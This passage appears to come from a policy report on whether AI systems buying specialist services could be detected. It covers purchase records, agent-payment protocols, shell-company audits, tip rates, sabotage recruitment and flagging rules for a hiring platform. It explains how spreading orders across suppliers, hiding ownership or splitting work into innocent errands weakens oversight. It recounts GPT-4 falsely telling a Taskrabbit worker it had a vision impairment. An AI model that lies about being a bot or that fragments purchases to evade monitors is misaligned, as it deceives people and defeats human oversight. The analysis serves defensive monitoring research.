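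A system that lacks one skill might buy only that step and do the rest itself. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the Manus agent failed a data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and 68.7% faster than the person working alone. Buying a single step would shorten the specialist's working time, but the search, the identity check and the wait for a free slot would remain, so these delays would take up a larger share of the project's total time.

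### Ordering several things at once

An AI system can handle many conversations at the same time, so parallel buying is easier for it than for a person with a telephone. Luna listed its jobs on several sites at once and wrote to several painters before choosing one.

An AI system can also order the same service from several suppliers at once. Suppose each of three suppliers has a one in three chance of delivering within a week, independently of the others. A buyer that orders from one of them has a 33% chance of getting a result within the week, and a buyer that orders from all three has a 70% chance. Ordering from all three costs three times as much and creates three sets of records, and staff at three suppliers see the request. Duplicate results can also help a buyer check an analysis it can't judge itself, because it may notice when the three specialists disagree. Their agreement is weaker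 evidence if they all used the same method.

Parallel orders help less when one result determines what to ask for next. The buyer could order several versions of the second service in advance, one for each way the first might turn out. With three possible outcomes at each step, it would need three versions of the second service and nine of the third. That soon becomes expensive, and open-ended research may have outcomes nobody can list beforehand. Such projects have to proceed mostly in sequence, and each new specialist adds a wait.

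## What records a purchase leaves and who can read them

The hypothetical sample analysis took a fast AI buyer 13 days. In that time the buyer dealt with a platform, a supplier, a bank and a courier, and each recorded its own part of the purchase. Those records can help stop the purchase only if somebody reads them while the order is still open, which depends on who holds each record and what it takes to get access.

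### From the account to the tax report

Suppose the AI system opens an account on a freelance platform and posts the job on day 0. It agrees terms with a specialist by day 1.5. By day 3.5 it has passed the identity and credit checks and paid into escrow. The specialist starts on day 8.5 and finishes on day 11.5, and the courier delivers on day 12.5. The rules on records differ between countries, so the periods and powers in the table are examples.

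| Record | Who holds it | How long they keep it | When others can first see it | What opens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and identity check | Platform, bank | Banks: at least five years after the account closes | When investigators ask | A subpoena or similar order |
| Job post | Platform | Platform's own policy | Day 0, if posts are public | Nothing, or a free account |
| Messages | Platform, buyer, supplier | Platform's own policy | When someone shares them or investigators ask | The supplier's consent, or in the US usually a warrant |
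| Contract | Buyer, supplier, sometimes the platform | Often six years in England, the usual time limit for suing | When someone shares it or investigators ask | Either party's consent, or a court order |
| Payment | Banks, card network, platform | Banks: at least five years | Day 3.5, to the bank's own monitoring | A subpoena, or a report by the bank itself |
| Shipment | Courier, and customs if it crosses a border | Five years for US import records | Often before arrival, to customs | Customs officers need no order; police may |
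| Tax report | Platform, tax authority | Platforms in the EU: five to ten years | The following January | The platform files it; tax secrecy limits who else sees it |

The five-year minimum for banks comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Stopping a two-week purchase requires far less than five years of records. The long retention period is more useful when the AI buys several things, because an investigator who becomes suspicious of the fourth order can look back at the first three and estimate what the buyer still lacks.

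An investigator needs a reason to ask for the bank's file, and that reason usually has to come from outside the file. The job post is the only record that strangers may be able to read from the start, but the buyer writes it and decides how much to reveal.

The messages between the buyer and the specialist probably describe the job in the most detail. In the US, a platform normally can't give investigators the contents of private messages without a warrant, although the Stored Communications Act lets it do so voluntarily in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A specialist who receives a worrying message can show it to the police immediately, without a warrant, though a confidentiality clause might make them hesitate.

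The buyer's bank sees the payment early but learns little from it. With escrow, the money goes to the platform first, so the bank may not know which specialist the buyer has hired. Customs can learn more, because the EU and the US require advance data on many incoming parcels, including a description of the contents. But if the specialist delivers the result as a file, customs has nothing to inspect.

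The platform comes closest to having a full record of the purchase, because it holds the account, the post, the messages and the escrow payment. If the buyer orders directly from a laboratory, the laboratory holds most of that information, and no platform can compare the order with the buyer's other jobs.

### Reports that arrive after the year ends

Tax authorities receive some records without asking, but too late to stop most purchases. Under DAC7, an EU directive on tax cooperation, platforms report what their sellers earned, including earnings from personal services, by 31 January of the following year. National tax authorities exchange the data by the end of February. If the sample analysis ends on 15 March, the tax office may not receive a record of it for more than ten months. Even for a purchase on 31 December, the platform has a month to report.

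The American Form 1099-K follows a similar calendar. The platform sends the form to the seller by 31 January and, if it files electronically, has until the end of March to send it to the tax authority. Since a 2025 change in the law, federal rules require payment platforms to report only sellers who receive more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions a year, so a specialist could earn a good living from a few large commissions without being reported.

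Faster reporting would not help much, because both systems exist to tax the seller's income. They report how much a specialist earned, by quarter under DAC7 and by month on Form 1099-K, but not who paid or for what.

To file the reports, platforms have to collect sellers' names, addresses and tax numbers. Investigators who already suspect a buyer could use that information to find the people who worked for it and ask them what they were told to do.

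### Logs of the AI's own work

When an AI system does the work itself on its developer's servers, the developer can log every instruction, tool use and file change. One company then holds the whole record and can search an entry seconds after the event, subject to its own rules and its customer contracts. It can also shut the system down without asking anyone else.

Purchases spread the same information among unconnected organisations. If the five services in the earlier example come from five suppliers, through five platforms and five couriers, then 15 organisations and the buyer's bank each hold some of the records. Each may have an accurate record of something that looks ordinary. The five purchases produce far more records than a single log, but this need not make the project more visible, because anyone who wants to understand it has to find the organisations, persuade or compel them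 to share their records, and match those records up.

Some parties to a purchase can see much more of its records than others, as happened at Andon Market. Andon Labs had set up Luna's accounts, so it could presumably have read everything Luna wrote to painters and checked what Luna paid them. The artist who painted the mural had records only of their own dealings with Luna on that one job.

A developer's log would also cover purchases, because the AI has to write a job post or message before sending it. For a system running on the developer's servers, the developer may be the only party that can see the whole series of orders placed with different suppliers. Outside records are therefore less important than one would expect from their number, at least when the log is complete and somebody is checking it.

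Developers do not always have logs of what a model did, or read the logs they have. A large developer produces more logs than its staff could read, so software has to select which ones they look at. Some developers also offer business customers the option of having no transcripts kept. When someone misuses an open-weight model on a private machine, that person may hold the only log.

Outside records are also harder to falsify. A misaligned AI that gained access to its developer's systems might alter its own log, but it would also have to break into a bank to change the payment record. Even incomplete outside records could then show that the log is wrong.

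### What agent payment systems add

An ordinary card payment carries little information about whether a person or software chose the purchase. Merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange details of what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains standards for card payments, is developing a framework that would give them access to those details. Such efforts are generally called *know your agent*, meaning checks that identify a software agent, the party behind it and what it may buy.

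Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called mandates to show what an AI agent is allowed to buy. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch. The technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate gives the merchant cryptographic proof that the agent may buy a particular order, and a payment mandate gives the payment companies proof that it may pay for that order.

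If the user is present, they see and approve the final order. Otherwise they approve a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the final order with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies must check that the order falls within the limits. Mandates could stop an agent that tries to exceed its authority if the merchant uses the protocol, but loose limits can still allow an order the user would have refused.

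The protocol also splits the record between organisations. The merchant can keep the checkout mandate, which concerns the contents of the order. The payment companies receive the payment mandate, which identifies the order by a *hash*, a short code computed from it. The hash can confirm that a payment belongs to a given order without revealing its contents. This protects customers' privacy, but a bank with doubts about a payment may have to ask the merchant what the agent bought. The specification leaves open how long the parties keep mandates and how an investigator would retrieve them.

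Visa and Mastercard focus more on recognising the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives registered agents tokens to use in place of a card number. Visa is testing its Trusted Agent Protocol in a live pilot with two payment platforms, BILL and Billtrust. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, Daly (2026) explains that Billtrust uses the protocol to authenticate an agent that starts an invoice payment, and BILL then completes the payment. Such a credential is evidence that a known agent made the request, but not that the agent's owner wanted the purchase or that the purchase has a harmless purpose.

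A pilot by Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, goes further in defining what the agent may do. Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, let an agent manage euros in a Frankfurt account under a digitally signed mandate. The agent could request currency trades. Kinexys's own agent checked its identity, its authority and the request, and could then make the trade, refuse it or pass it to a person for review. Review would involve a human, but that person would see a currency trade and not a commission for specialist work. Daly considers both pilots far from the point where agents independently choose vendors and negotiate terms, as an AI system buying expertise would need to do.

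Recognition across companies is at an earlier stage. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Know your agent'* that the payments company Ant International began working with Visa and Mastercard in September on a shared framework for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces. Zhuoqun Bian, an executive at a sister company, said a bank would need to know who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it.

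None of these systems reveals much about an agent that does not declare itself. If it uses its owner's login and card, the merchant sees what looks like an ordinary customer and has no mandate to inspect. Even once most honest agents carry a credential, merchants would need some other way to tell software from people before they could treat a missing one as suspicious, because human customers don't carry one either.

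Honest agents may also currently have little reason to disclose that they are AIs. Bruce Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026) reproduces an email from a self-described AI agent that had spent 20 hours trying to earn money online. The sender reported that tests for automated visitors and blocks on its network address stopped it before any identity check did, and that sites treated it the same way whether or not it said it was an AI. Schneier, a security expert, accepted that a person might have written the email, so this is weak evidence. If the account is accurate, those sites kept out an automated visitor without finding out whose it was.

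### Payments on a public ledger

Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. The ledger usually shows everyone the payments but not the names behind them, whereas a bank knows its customers' names and keeps their payments private. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that Bitcoin and Ethereum balances belong to addresses derived from cryptographic keys. Anyone can see how much one address sent to another, but the ledger does not record who controls either address. Some other blockchains may hide more.

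This is the easiest record in the trail to access. It normally appears within minutes, nobody needs a warrant to read it, and nobody can delete it. But it contains so little that a payment for a laboratory analysis may look just like a payment for a used bicycle, and only the supplier's records would show the difference.

Names can enter the record when people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods. Many governments require exchanges to identify their customers, although enforcement varies. A specialist who converts their fee into dollars may have to show a passport, which identifies the specialist but not the buyer. Whether any exchange has identified the buyer depends on how the buyer got its funds.

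Marino and Juels add that it may be hard to tell whether a person or an AI agent is using an address. They fear that an AI system could acquire resources through routine trading and go unnoticed among other trades until it was too late. They call for research into signs that software controls an account, so that wallets and exchanges could look for them.

A public ledger can undermine its users' anonymity. Once an investigator links an address to a name, they can read every payment that address has ever made, whereas with a bank account they would first have to obtain the statements. One careful supplier who identifies a customer could therefore expose that customer's other purchases from the same address, including those from suppliers who never asked who the customer was.

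A purchase made through a *smart contract* leaves a permanent public record but might involve no human contact. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can release a payment automatically when its conditions are met. Marino and Juels point out that a supplier selling computing power this way may not know that its customer is an AI agent, or may not check who is buying at all.

### Whether the name belongs to the buyer

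A record with a name on it is useful only if the name leads to the buyer. A common obstacle is the *shell company*, which has no real business but can hold a bank account and sign contracts. International rules require the firms that set up shell companies to identify the *beneficial owner*, the person who really owns or controls the company. Three political scientists tested whether these firms comply.

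For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as a range of customers, some made to look like money launderers or corrupt officials, and asked for untraceable companies. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and compares the first round, from 2010–11, with a repeat in 2020–21. In the first round the team made 7,146 approaches by email to nearly 3,800 firms in over 170 jurisdictions. The emails came from 21 invented consultants, each with a common name from his supposed home country, who asked what a company would cost and which identity documents they would have to provide.

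| Outcome | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm wanted authenticated identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm accepted a copy without authentication | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm wanted no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

Among the firms that replied in the first round, 22% asked for no identification, and about 48% asked for either none or only an unauthenticated copy. The second-round results look slightly worse, but the researchers used a different pool of firms and caution against drawing strong conclusions from the change.

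They also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer that required no identification. They divided one by the share of approaches that produced such an offer, which gave about 11 in the first round and 10 in the second. Offshore centres were stricter than their reputation suggests. In the first round, a customer would have needed more than 25 approaches there on average, compared with about 10 in the wealthy countries of the OECD. Software can send ten emails with hardly more work than one, so even if most firms follow the identification rule, an investigator may still be left with a company whose owner nobody has identified.

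In the later experiment, described in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman legally formed their own companies and approached about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, seeking bank accounts. They varied the apparent risk by changing the country of registration and the wording of the email. The low-risk companies were registered in Australia and New Zealand, and others in places with a reputation for secrecy, corruption or terrorism. In some emails, they openly said that the owner would not reveal his identity. They also varied the figure they gave for each company's recent business, from $500,000 to $30 million.

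Banks answered 22.7% of 15,563 emails, and their answers varied little with the differences in risk. They refused more often when an email demanded secrecy or had links to terrorism risk. But banks that were willing to deal with a risky customer did not generally ask for more proof of who owned the company, and the amount of money made no significant difference. The 116 scholars the researchers had asked to predict the results expected much larger effects.

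Findley and his co-authors think banks follow fixed procedures, which they call organisational scripts. In their summary of the journal version, *Banking bad?* (2024), they report that banks only marginally distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all. If that is right, a bank might give an unusual customer, such as an AI system acting for a new company, the same form as everyone else. The form could still stop the AI system, but the bank would not necessarily examine it more closely than other customers.

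The experiments measured what firms wrote in emails, and some firms might have asked for more information before opening an account. A bank's failure to reply is also hard to interpret, because about three-quarters of the banks had ignored an innocuous test message too. Since then, the UK has begun requiring identity checks for company directors and owners, while the United States has exempted American companies from a law that would have made them report their owners to the Treasury.

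In the bank study, about a third of the banks and intermediaries that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. Findley and colleagues had representatives write on the companies' behalf, so a representative's passport would have met these requests, leaving the bank with a genuine document that did not identify the owner.

Even a perfect identity check identifies only the account holder, who may not know about the purchase or, in a case of misuse, may vouch for it. A know-your-agent credential could also identify the software that placed the order, but someone still has to register that software, and if it were registered in the name of a shell company, finding the owner would again be a problem.

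## Whether the people involved notice and report

An identity check establishes who holds an account, but the bank clerk who carries it out may have no idea what the customer is buying. The people who take the order, do the work or hand over the parcel see more of the purchase, and any of them might stop it. To do that, a person has to see something odd, care enough to act and know whom to tell. The chance that one contact leads to a useful report is therefore

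P(report) = P(notices) × P(acts, having noticed) × P(reaches the right person, having acted)

The example of five purchases in a row assumed a 10% chance of a flag on each order. If all the flags came from people, that could mean that 40% of the people involved notice something, half of those act, and half of those who act reach somebody who can use the report. If everyone who acted knew whom to tell, the chance per order would double to 20%, even if no more people noticed anything. With a 20-day response, the chance of a timely stop would then rise from 27% to 49%.

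### Two orders that alarmed a seller

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist from Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland supplier of microorganisms. According to HeraldNet, he used someone else's credentials and said he needed the bacteria for a book he was writing. A few days later he phoned to ask about his shipment. Depositions cited by The Cincinnati Enquirer indicate that his complaint about the missing vials made staff suspicious. They called the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which contacted Lancaster, where local health officials followed up.

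Harris phoned the supplier only because the order was delayed, and his conversation with an employee provided the clue. His written order had not stopped the sale, and according to HeraldNet, he might have succeeded if he hadn't called. Market delays can therefore lead to human contact as well as give people time to respond. They may lead to contact less often with an AI buyer, which might wait without complaint. But an AI might also send so many reminders that somebody wonders why the order is so urgent.

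The report did not prevent delivery, and federal agents reached Harris's home the day after the bacteria arrived. But police seized the bacteria before he could put them into usable form, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*. In April 1997 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation, according to The Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*. His plea agreement also barred him from obtaining infectious organisms except through verified work at an approved laboratory.

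Two businesses reported Khalid Aldawsari's order in Texas. On 1 February 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI that he had tried to buy a chemical that has legitimate uses but can also be used to make an explosive. He had asked the supplier to send it to a freight company, which would hold it for him. According to the US Department of Justice, the freight company returned the order and called the police. The two reports may not have been independent. emptywheel's *FBI Gets Its Lone Wolf Just in Time for PATRIOT Debate* (2011), a blog post about the FBI agent's affidavit, notes that the freight company may have called as early as 30 January, and that the affidavit does not make clear whether this call led the FBI to the supplier.

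Aldawsari said he was associated with a university and wanted the chemical for "off-campus, personal research". Courthouse News reports that he cancelled the order because the supplier's questions frustrated him. But according to the complaint, he had also bought various other bomb-making materials, so cancelling it would not necessarily have ended his plans.

At the FBI's request, the supplier called Aldawsari on 3 February, and an agent posing as an employee called him on 8 February. Agents also traced his online purchases and secretly searched his home, computer, email accounts and diary. They arrested him on 23 February, according to the Associated Press (2011), 22 days after the supplier's report. The order had failed almost immediately, and the FBI spent most of the response time finding out what else he was doing.

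The suspicious order was worth only $435, so the amount alone would probably not have drawn a bank's attention, but the supplier could see what the money was for. In November 2012, after the successful prosecution, the US Department of Justice listed the supplier's report among the evidence the government had presented.

These cases show that a seller who sees only one item can expose a larger plan, but not how often this happens, because purchases that nobody questions rarely appear in court records.

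### From a doubt to a report

A person can notice something odd and still carry on with the job. The best-known example involving AI dates from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. To get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, the model messaged a worker on Taskrabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that a vision impairment made it hard to see the images. The worker then solved the puzzle. A researcher had helped the model use the website.

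The worker had guessed correctly, but he checked only with the buyer and accepted a false answer. Aldawsari's supplier also questioned the buyer, but it did not rely on his answers and reported the order to the FBI.

Krook describes workers who suspect a crime but take a "don't ask questions" approach, and notes that this wilful ignorance may be enough to make them criminally liable. Freelancers also have a financial reason to stay quiet, since they lose the fee if they refuse a job and may also lose time to an investigation if they report it. A supplier with hundreds of customers can more easily give up a $435 sale. In some trades the law requires sellers to report suspicious orders, which leaves less to their judgement.

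Krook expects that courts may eventually require workers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. Under such a duty, someone who accepted a huge money transfer from an agent without checking its purpose could be negligent. Liability may make workers ask more questions at the start, but it could discourage people who become suspicious halfway through from reporting the job, since they would have to admit that they had helped. A rule that protects people who report promptly would reduce that problem.

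### Tips in workplace fraud

Workplace fraud offers much more evidence on how people expose hidden schemes. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. The median fraud had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

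| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or other monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

Automated monitoring found frauds sooner than tips did, but it found few of them. The two methods may also catch different kinds of fraud, so the table does not prove that software would have found the other cases faster.

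The figures for tips are less encouraging than they first appear, because employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. An employee may see the same colleague every day and know what the accounts normally look like, whereas a specialist who has received one order from a stranger is more like a vendor. Vendors' tips exposed only about 5% of all the frauds in the study, and vendors' and customers' tips together exposed at most 14%.

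A year is also much too long to catch the purchases in the earlier example, which took 39 days in total. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a workplace fraud may consist of small thefts that become noticeable only when they add up, while a single strange order can alarm a seller on the day it arrives. Even so, only a third of the frauds came to light within six months, so colleagues' suspicions often take a long time to lead to detection.

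The 43% is the share of discovered frauds that a tip exposed. The study can't include frauds that nobody found, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that somebody will report a fraud.

Having a place to report fraud seems to shorten it. The median fraud lasted 11 months in organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months in those without one. ACFE did not assign the channels at random, and an organisation that sets one up may well have other good controls. Still, the result fits the idea that some people don't report their suspicions because they don't know whom to tell.

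Whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a formal channel most often chose their direct supervisor, but a freelancer working from home has none. The freelancer could contact the platform or the police, who may not know what to do with a vague complaint about an odd customer. Even inside an organisation, a report can need several steps, and each one adds to the detection delay. In Harris's case, the employee's suspicion went through laboratory officials and the CDC before it reached Lancaster.

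### Saboteurs recruited online

Russia's use of online recruits for sabotage in Europe resembles how an AI system might hire people. A distant client contacts strangers, gives them small tasks and pays them, often without identifying itself. Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe* quotes a report on sabotage financing that calls this a "gig-economy era". Moscow denies the accusations.

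*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 people involved. About 95% of them were not formally affiliated with Russian intelligence. Nearly all wanted money, and around 90% acted with at least one other person.

Estimates of how many plots the authorities stopped differ widely. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. The perpetrators carried out 89 of them, and the authorities foiled 21, or 19%. The researchers thought the real number of foiled plots was significantly higher, because intelligence services don't always disclose them. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports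 that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. If that applied to the same period, they must have foiled at least 69 plots that the study did not count, which is possible but can't be checked by outsiders.

It is even harder to find out how the authorities discovered the plots. ICCT added 41 incidents in its update and identified 29 of them retrospectively, largely because many cases become public only after an investigation ends or new evidence emerges. It describes how Polish and Romanian authorities foiled a plan in October 2025 to send incendiary parcels to a courier company's building in Bucharest, but not what first alerted them. A recruit may have talked, or an intelligence service may have been reading the messages. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and investigators there rarely identify the perpetrators.

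There is more evidence about what the recruits knew. ICCT classes 26 of the 172 as supporters of the Kremlin, and all but one of those knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Many younger recruits did not know who the client was. In London on 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse that contained aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. According to the British investigation, they did not know they were working for Russia (Sahuquillo, 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*). ICCT puts the group behind the fire among the committed supporters, but that seems to fit the group's leader, Dylan Earl, better than the three who lit it.

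Those three still knew they were burning down a warehouse, and they filmed it, but they chose not to report it. Not knowing who the client was therefore can't explain every recruit's silence, and telling recruits who was really paying might not have changed their minds.

Other recruits know neither the client nor the purpose. An official of Ukraine's security service, the SSU, gave LB.ua (2026) the examples of someone photographing an object and someone carrying a package that turns out to contain a bomb. Recruiters also tend to start with simple, poorly paid tasks and later offer more serious ones for more money. The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* describes a man, named only as Serhiy S., who was asked to photograph shopping centres and industrial estates in Wrocław and was then offered $4,000 to set fire to a suitable place. By the time a task is obviously criminal, the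 recruit may already have taken money for the earlier ones and be afraid to go to the police.

Ukraine has tried to get reports before that point. The SSU's *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* asks people to report strangers who offer easy money for dubious tasks, such as delivering an unknown parcel or photographing a building. People can then report an offer without working out what it is for. At the end of 2024, the SSU launched a chatbot that asks for the recruiter's phone number or nickname, the network they used, and the target. These details could help investigators connect offers made to different people.

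The chatbot has received more than 10,000 reports. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025) credits it with helping the authorities detain more than 600 people over 18 months. But the chatbot was only a few months old when that article appeared in April 2025, so it can't have contributed to all of those arrests. Ukraine still suffers many attacks. The SSU says it recorded over 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026, that it and the police solved 249 of them, and that they prevented 84.

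Russia may now be relying less on strangers. Poland's internal security service says that Russian operations there depended mainly on one-time recruits in 2023, but shifted towards organised crime and people with military or police experience in 2024 and 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026)). Members of a criminal network have their own reasons to avoid the police, so this change probably reduces the number of tips.

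### The worker with one harmless piece

When an AI agent divides a job into harmless-looking errands, the workers may have nothing to report. Krook imagines a terrorist plot split into five legal errands, including renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event.

Criminal law has long dealt with people in this position through the *innocent agent* principle. An innocent agent is someone who unknowingly carries out a crime for another person, and the law treats that other person as the perpetrator. Krook cites an English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who did not know about the poison. Because she did not know, she also could not have warned anyone, and innocent agents cannot act as human touchpoints for the same reason.

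Involving more people can make detection less likely if each person sees less of the project. Suppose a specialist who saw a whole project would have a 50% chance of recognising its purpose, while five workers who each saw one piece would have a 1% chance each. If their chances are independent, there is only about a 5% chance that at least one of the five would become suspicious, a tenth of the specialist's chance.

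The argument is strongest for errands, where the worker can do a good job without knowing the reason. Skilled work often requires more context. An engineer designing a component will want to know what it connects to and what conditions it must withstand, and a consultant can hardly give useful advice without hearing about the problem. But some skilled services need little explanation, such as a routine test on a numbered sample. The laboratory staff who run the test may know less about the customer's aims than a courier who delivers to the customer's address.

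It also matters whether the piece is harmless on its own. Harris's and Aldawsari's suppliers each saw one order and knew nothing of the wider plan, but the item was sensitive and the customer did not behave like a normal buyer of it. Krook's example depends on goods and services that thousands of people buy for ordinary reasons. A monitor can therefore rely more on sellers of a few specialised products to report suspicious orders than on freelancers in general.

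An innocent worker may still help investigators later. Krook points out that when an AI agent's user has hidden their identity, the workers may be the only people investigators can identify. The workers may also have messages in which the agent explained what its user wanted. These messages would help investigators reconstruct the effort, and perhaps stop the rest of it if other purchases were still under way.

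### Whether an AI buyer still alarms anyone

The Taskrabbit worker's question in 2023 suggests that a robot customer would at least have surprised him. People who list themselves on RentAHuman in 2026 want AI agents to hire them, so an AI buyer won't surprise them. Several applicants for jobs at Luna's shop were wary, which suggests that dealing with an AI can still matter to people elsewhere. But those who accepted jobs went on to work for Luna, and nobody has shown that people often report a customer because they recognise it as an AI.

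Suppliers would have good reason to react less strongly to learning that a buyer is an AI if AI systems came to place a larger share of ordinary orders. The discovery is evidence of harm only if AI systems place a larger share of harmful orders than of ordinary ones. If they place half of the harmful orders and 1% of the ordinary ones, learning that a buyer is an AI multiplies the odds that the order is harmful by 50. If they come to place half of the ordinary orders too, the discovery no longer changes those odds.

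Odd requests may also become less useful as a warning. Krook quotes a RentAHuman listing in which an agent asked for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. The job was probably harmless, but a worker who sees many such listings will struggle to tell which ones to report. A chemical supplier can compare an order with those of a narrower range of normal customers. Aldawsari's delivery address and explanation would have looked wrong for that product whether the student or his software had sent the order.

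## What hiring platforms and suppliers can flag

RentAHuman can compare a new post with every other job on the platform before anyone applies, whereas a worker sees only one job at a time. In the sample analysis that took 13 days, the platform could have flagged the post on day 0, which would have left the longest possible intervention window. Mehta and Deshkumar used the platform's public listings to test how much such a comparison could reveal.

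### Signs that software posted the job

On 20 February 2026, the site showed 303 job posts, dating from 5 February onwards. Each post carried an account identifier whose prefix showed how the poster had connected. Posters used the website for 204 posts, an API (an interface that lets programs send requests directly) for 52, and the Model Context Protocol (a standard that lets AI models use outside tools) for 47. About a third of the posts (99) therefore came through channels built for software. Software may have written more than that, because a program can also operate the website, or fewer, because a person can use an API key.

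Workers who relied on the site's label would not have known any of this. The label was a separate field for the type of poster, and it read "human" for 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 from the software channels. RentAHuman's server assigned the prefixes, so the company already had better information than it showed in the label. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that the company show workers which channel a job came through.

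They also looked for three signs of automation in the posts themselves. The first was timing. In the software channels, 42% of posts came less than a minute after the previous one, compared with 17% on the website. The busiest account posted 20 jobs under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts.

The second sign was repeated templates. Software that compared the titles found 55 groups of near-duplicates, including several versions of the same programming job from a single account. The third was *callback addresses*, web addresses where workers submit results for a program to collect. One series of posts asked people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to such an address. Some of the addresses pointed to the poster's own computer and would not have worked for anyone else, a mistake that a person would probably have noticed.

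Each of the five busiest software accounts showed at least two of these signs, which makes automation likely. A single sign is weaker evidence, since a person can paste the same text 20 times and an ordinary business can collect answers through a web form.

### Seven rules and one false positive

To find harmful jobs, two coders labelled every post as relevant to security or not. Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple rules and ran them on the same posts.

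| What the rule looks for | Posts flagged | Counted as abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 4 |
| Contact or payment outside the platform | 18 | 18 |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | 1 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Paid social media follows | 5 | 5 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 51 |

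The rules produced only one false positive in 303 posts, but that probably overstates how well they would work on new posts. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that they avoided circularity by finishing the labels before they wrote the rules. That kept the rules from influencing most of the labels, but they could still fit the rules to posts they had already labeled, and they had no second set of posts to test the rules on. When the rules caught two posts that one coder had found borderline, the coders looked again and counted both as abuse. The count of false positives also leaves out obvious tests and spam.

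The totals do not agree either. The study sorts harmful posts into six classes, including credential fraud, impersonation and reconnaissance, but these total 35 posts, not 51. If 35 is correct, at least 17 of the 52 flags (about a third) were wrong.

It is also unclear how many of the jobs were filled. The study reports that 295 of the 303 posts were at least partly filled, but elsewhere it gives a fill rate of 0.8% of the 12,049 places on offer. The 295 may be a count of filled places, though the rate would then be about 2.4%. The study also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. It is therefore better evidence of what people and agents asked for than of what they got.

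Much of the abuse was crude. Some posts openly asked for accounts in bulk with shared passwords and stayed up, apparently because the site had no moderation. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a more careful poster could evade the rules, which they call a minimum.

The rules are also a poor fit for purchases of expertise. The rule for posts offering many openings at a low price produced 35 of the flags, and at least 14 posts matched only that rule. Someone who needs a specialist wants one person and expects to pay well. The sample contained a few skilled jobs from software channels, such as seven programming and design tasks from an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently run from inside a code editor. Such tasks might match none of the seven rules, whether the code was for a shopping site or for something dangerous.

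Some of the abuse may leave no payment record. One of the researchers applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. In such a case, the job post may be all that a monitor can see.

### Software buyers and dangerous purposes

A platform can ask whether a buyer is software and whether the purpose is dangerous, and the answers often differ. An agent that called itself Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for a 3D modeller to design a robot shell, with exact dimensions and the explanation "I need a body". The buyer was probably software and the work was skilled, but the request was odd rather than obviously harmful. By contrast, someone using the ordinary website offered $60 an hour for a software engineer to impersonate another person in job interviews and daily meetings.

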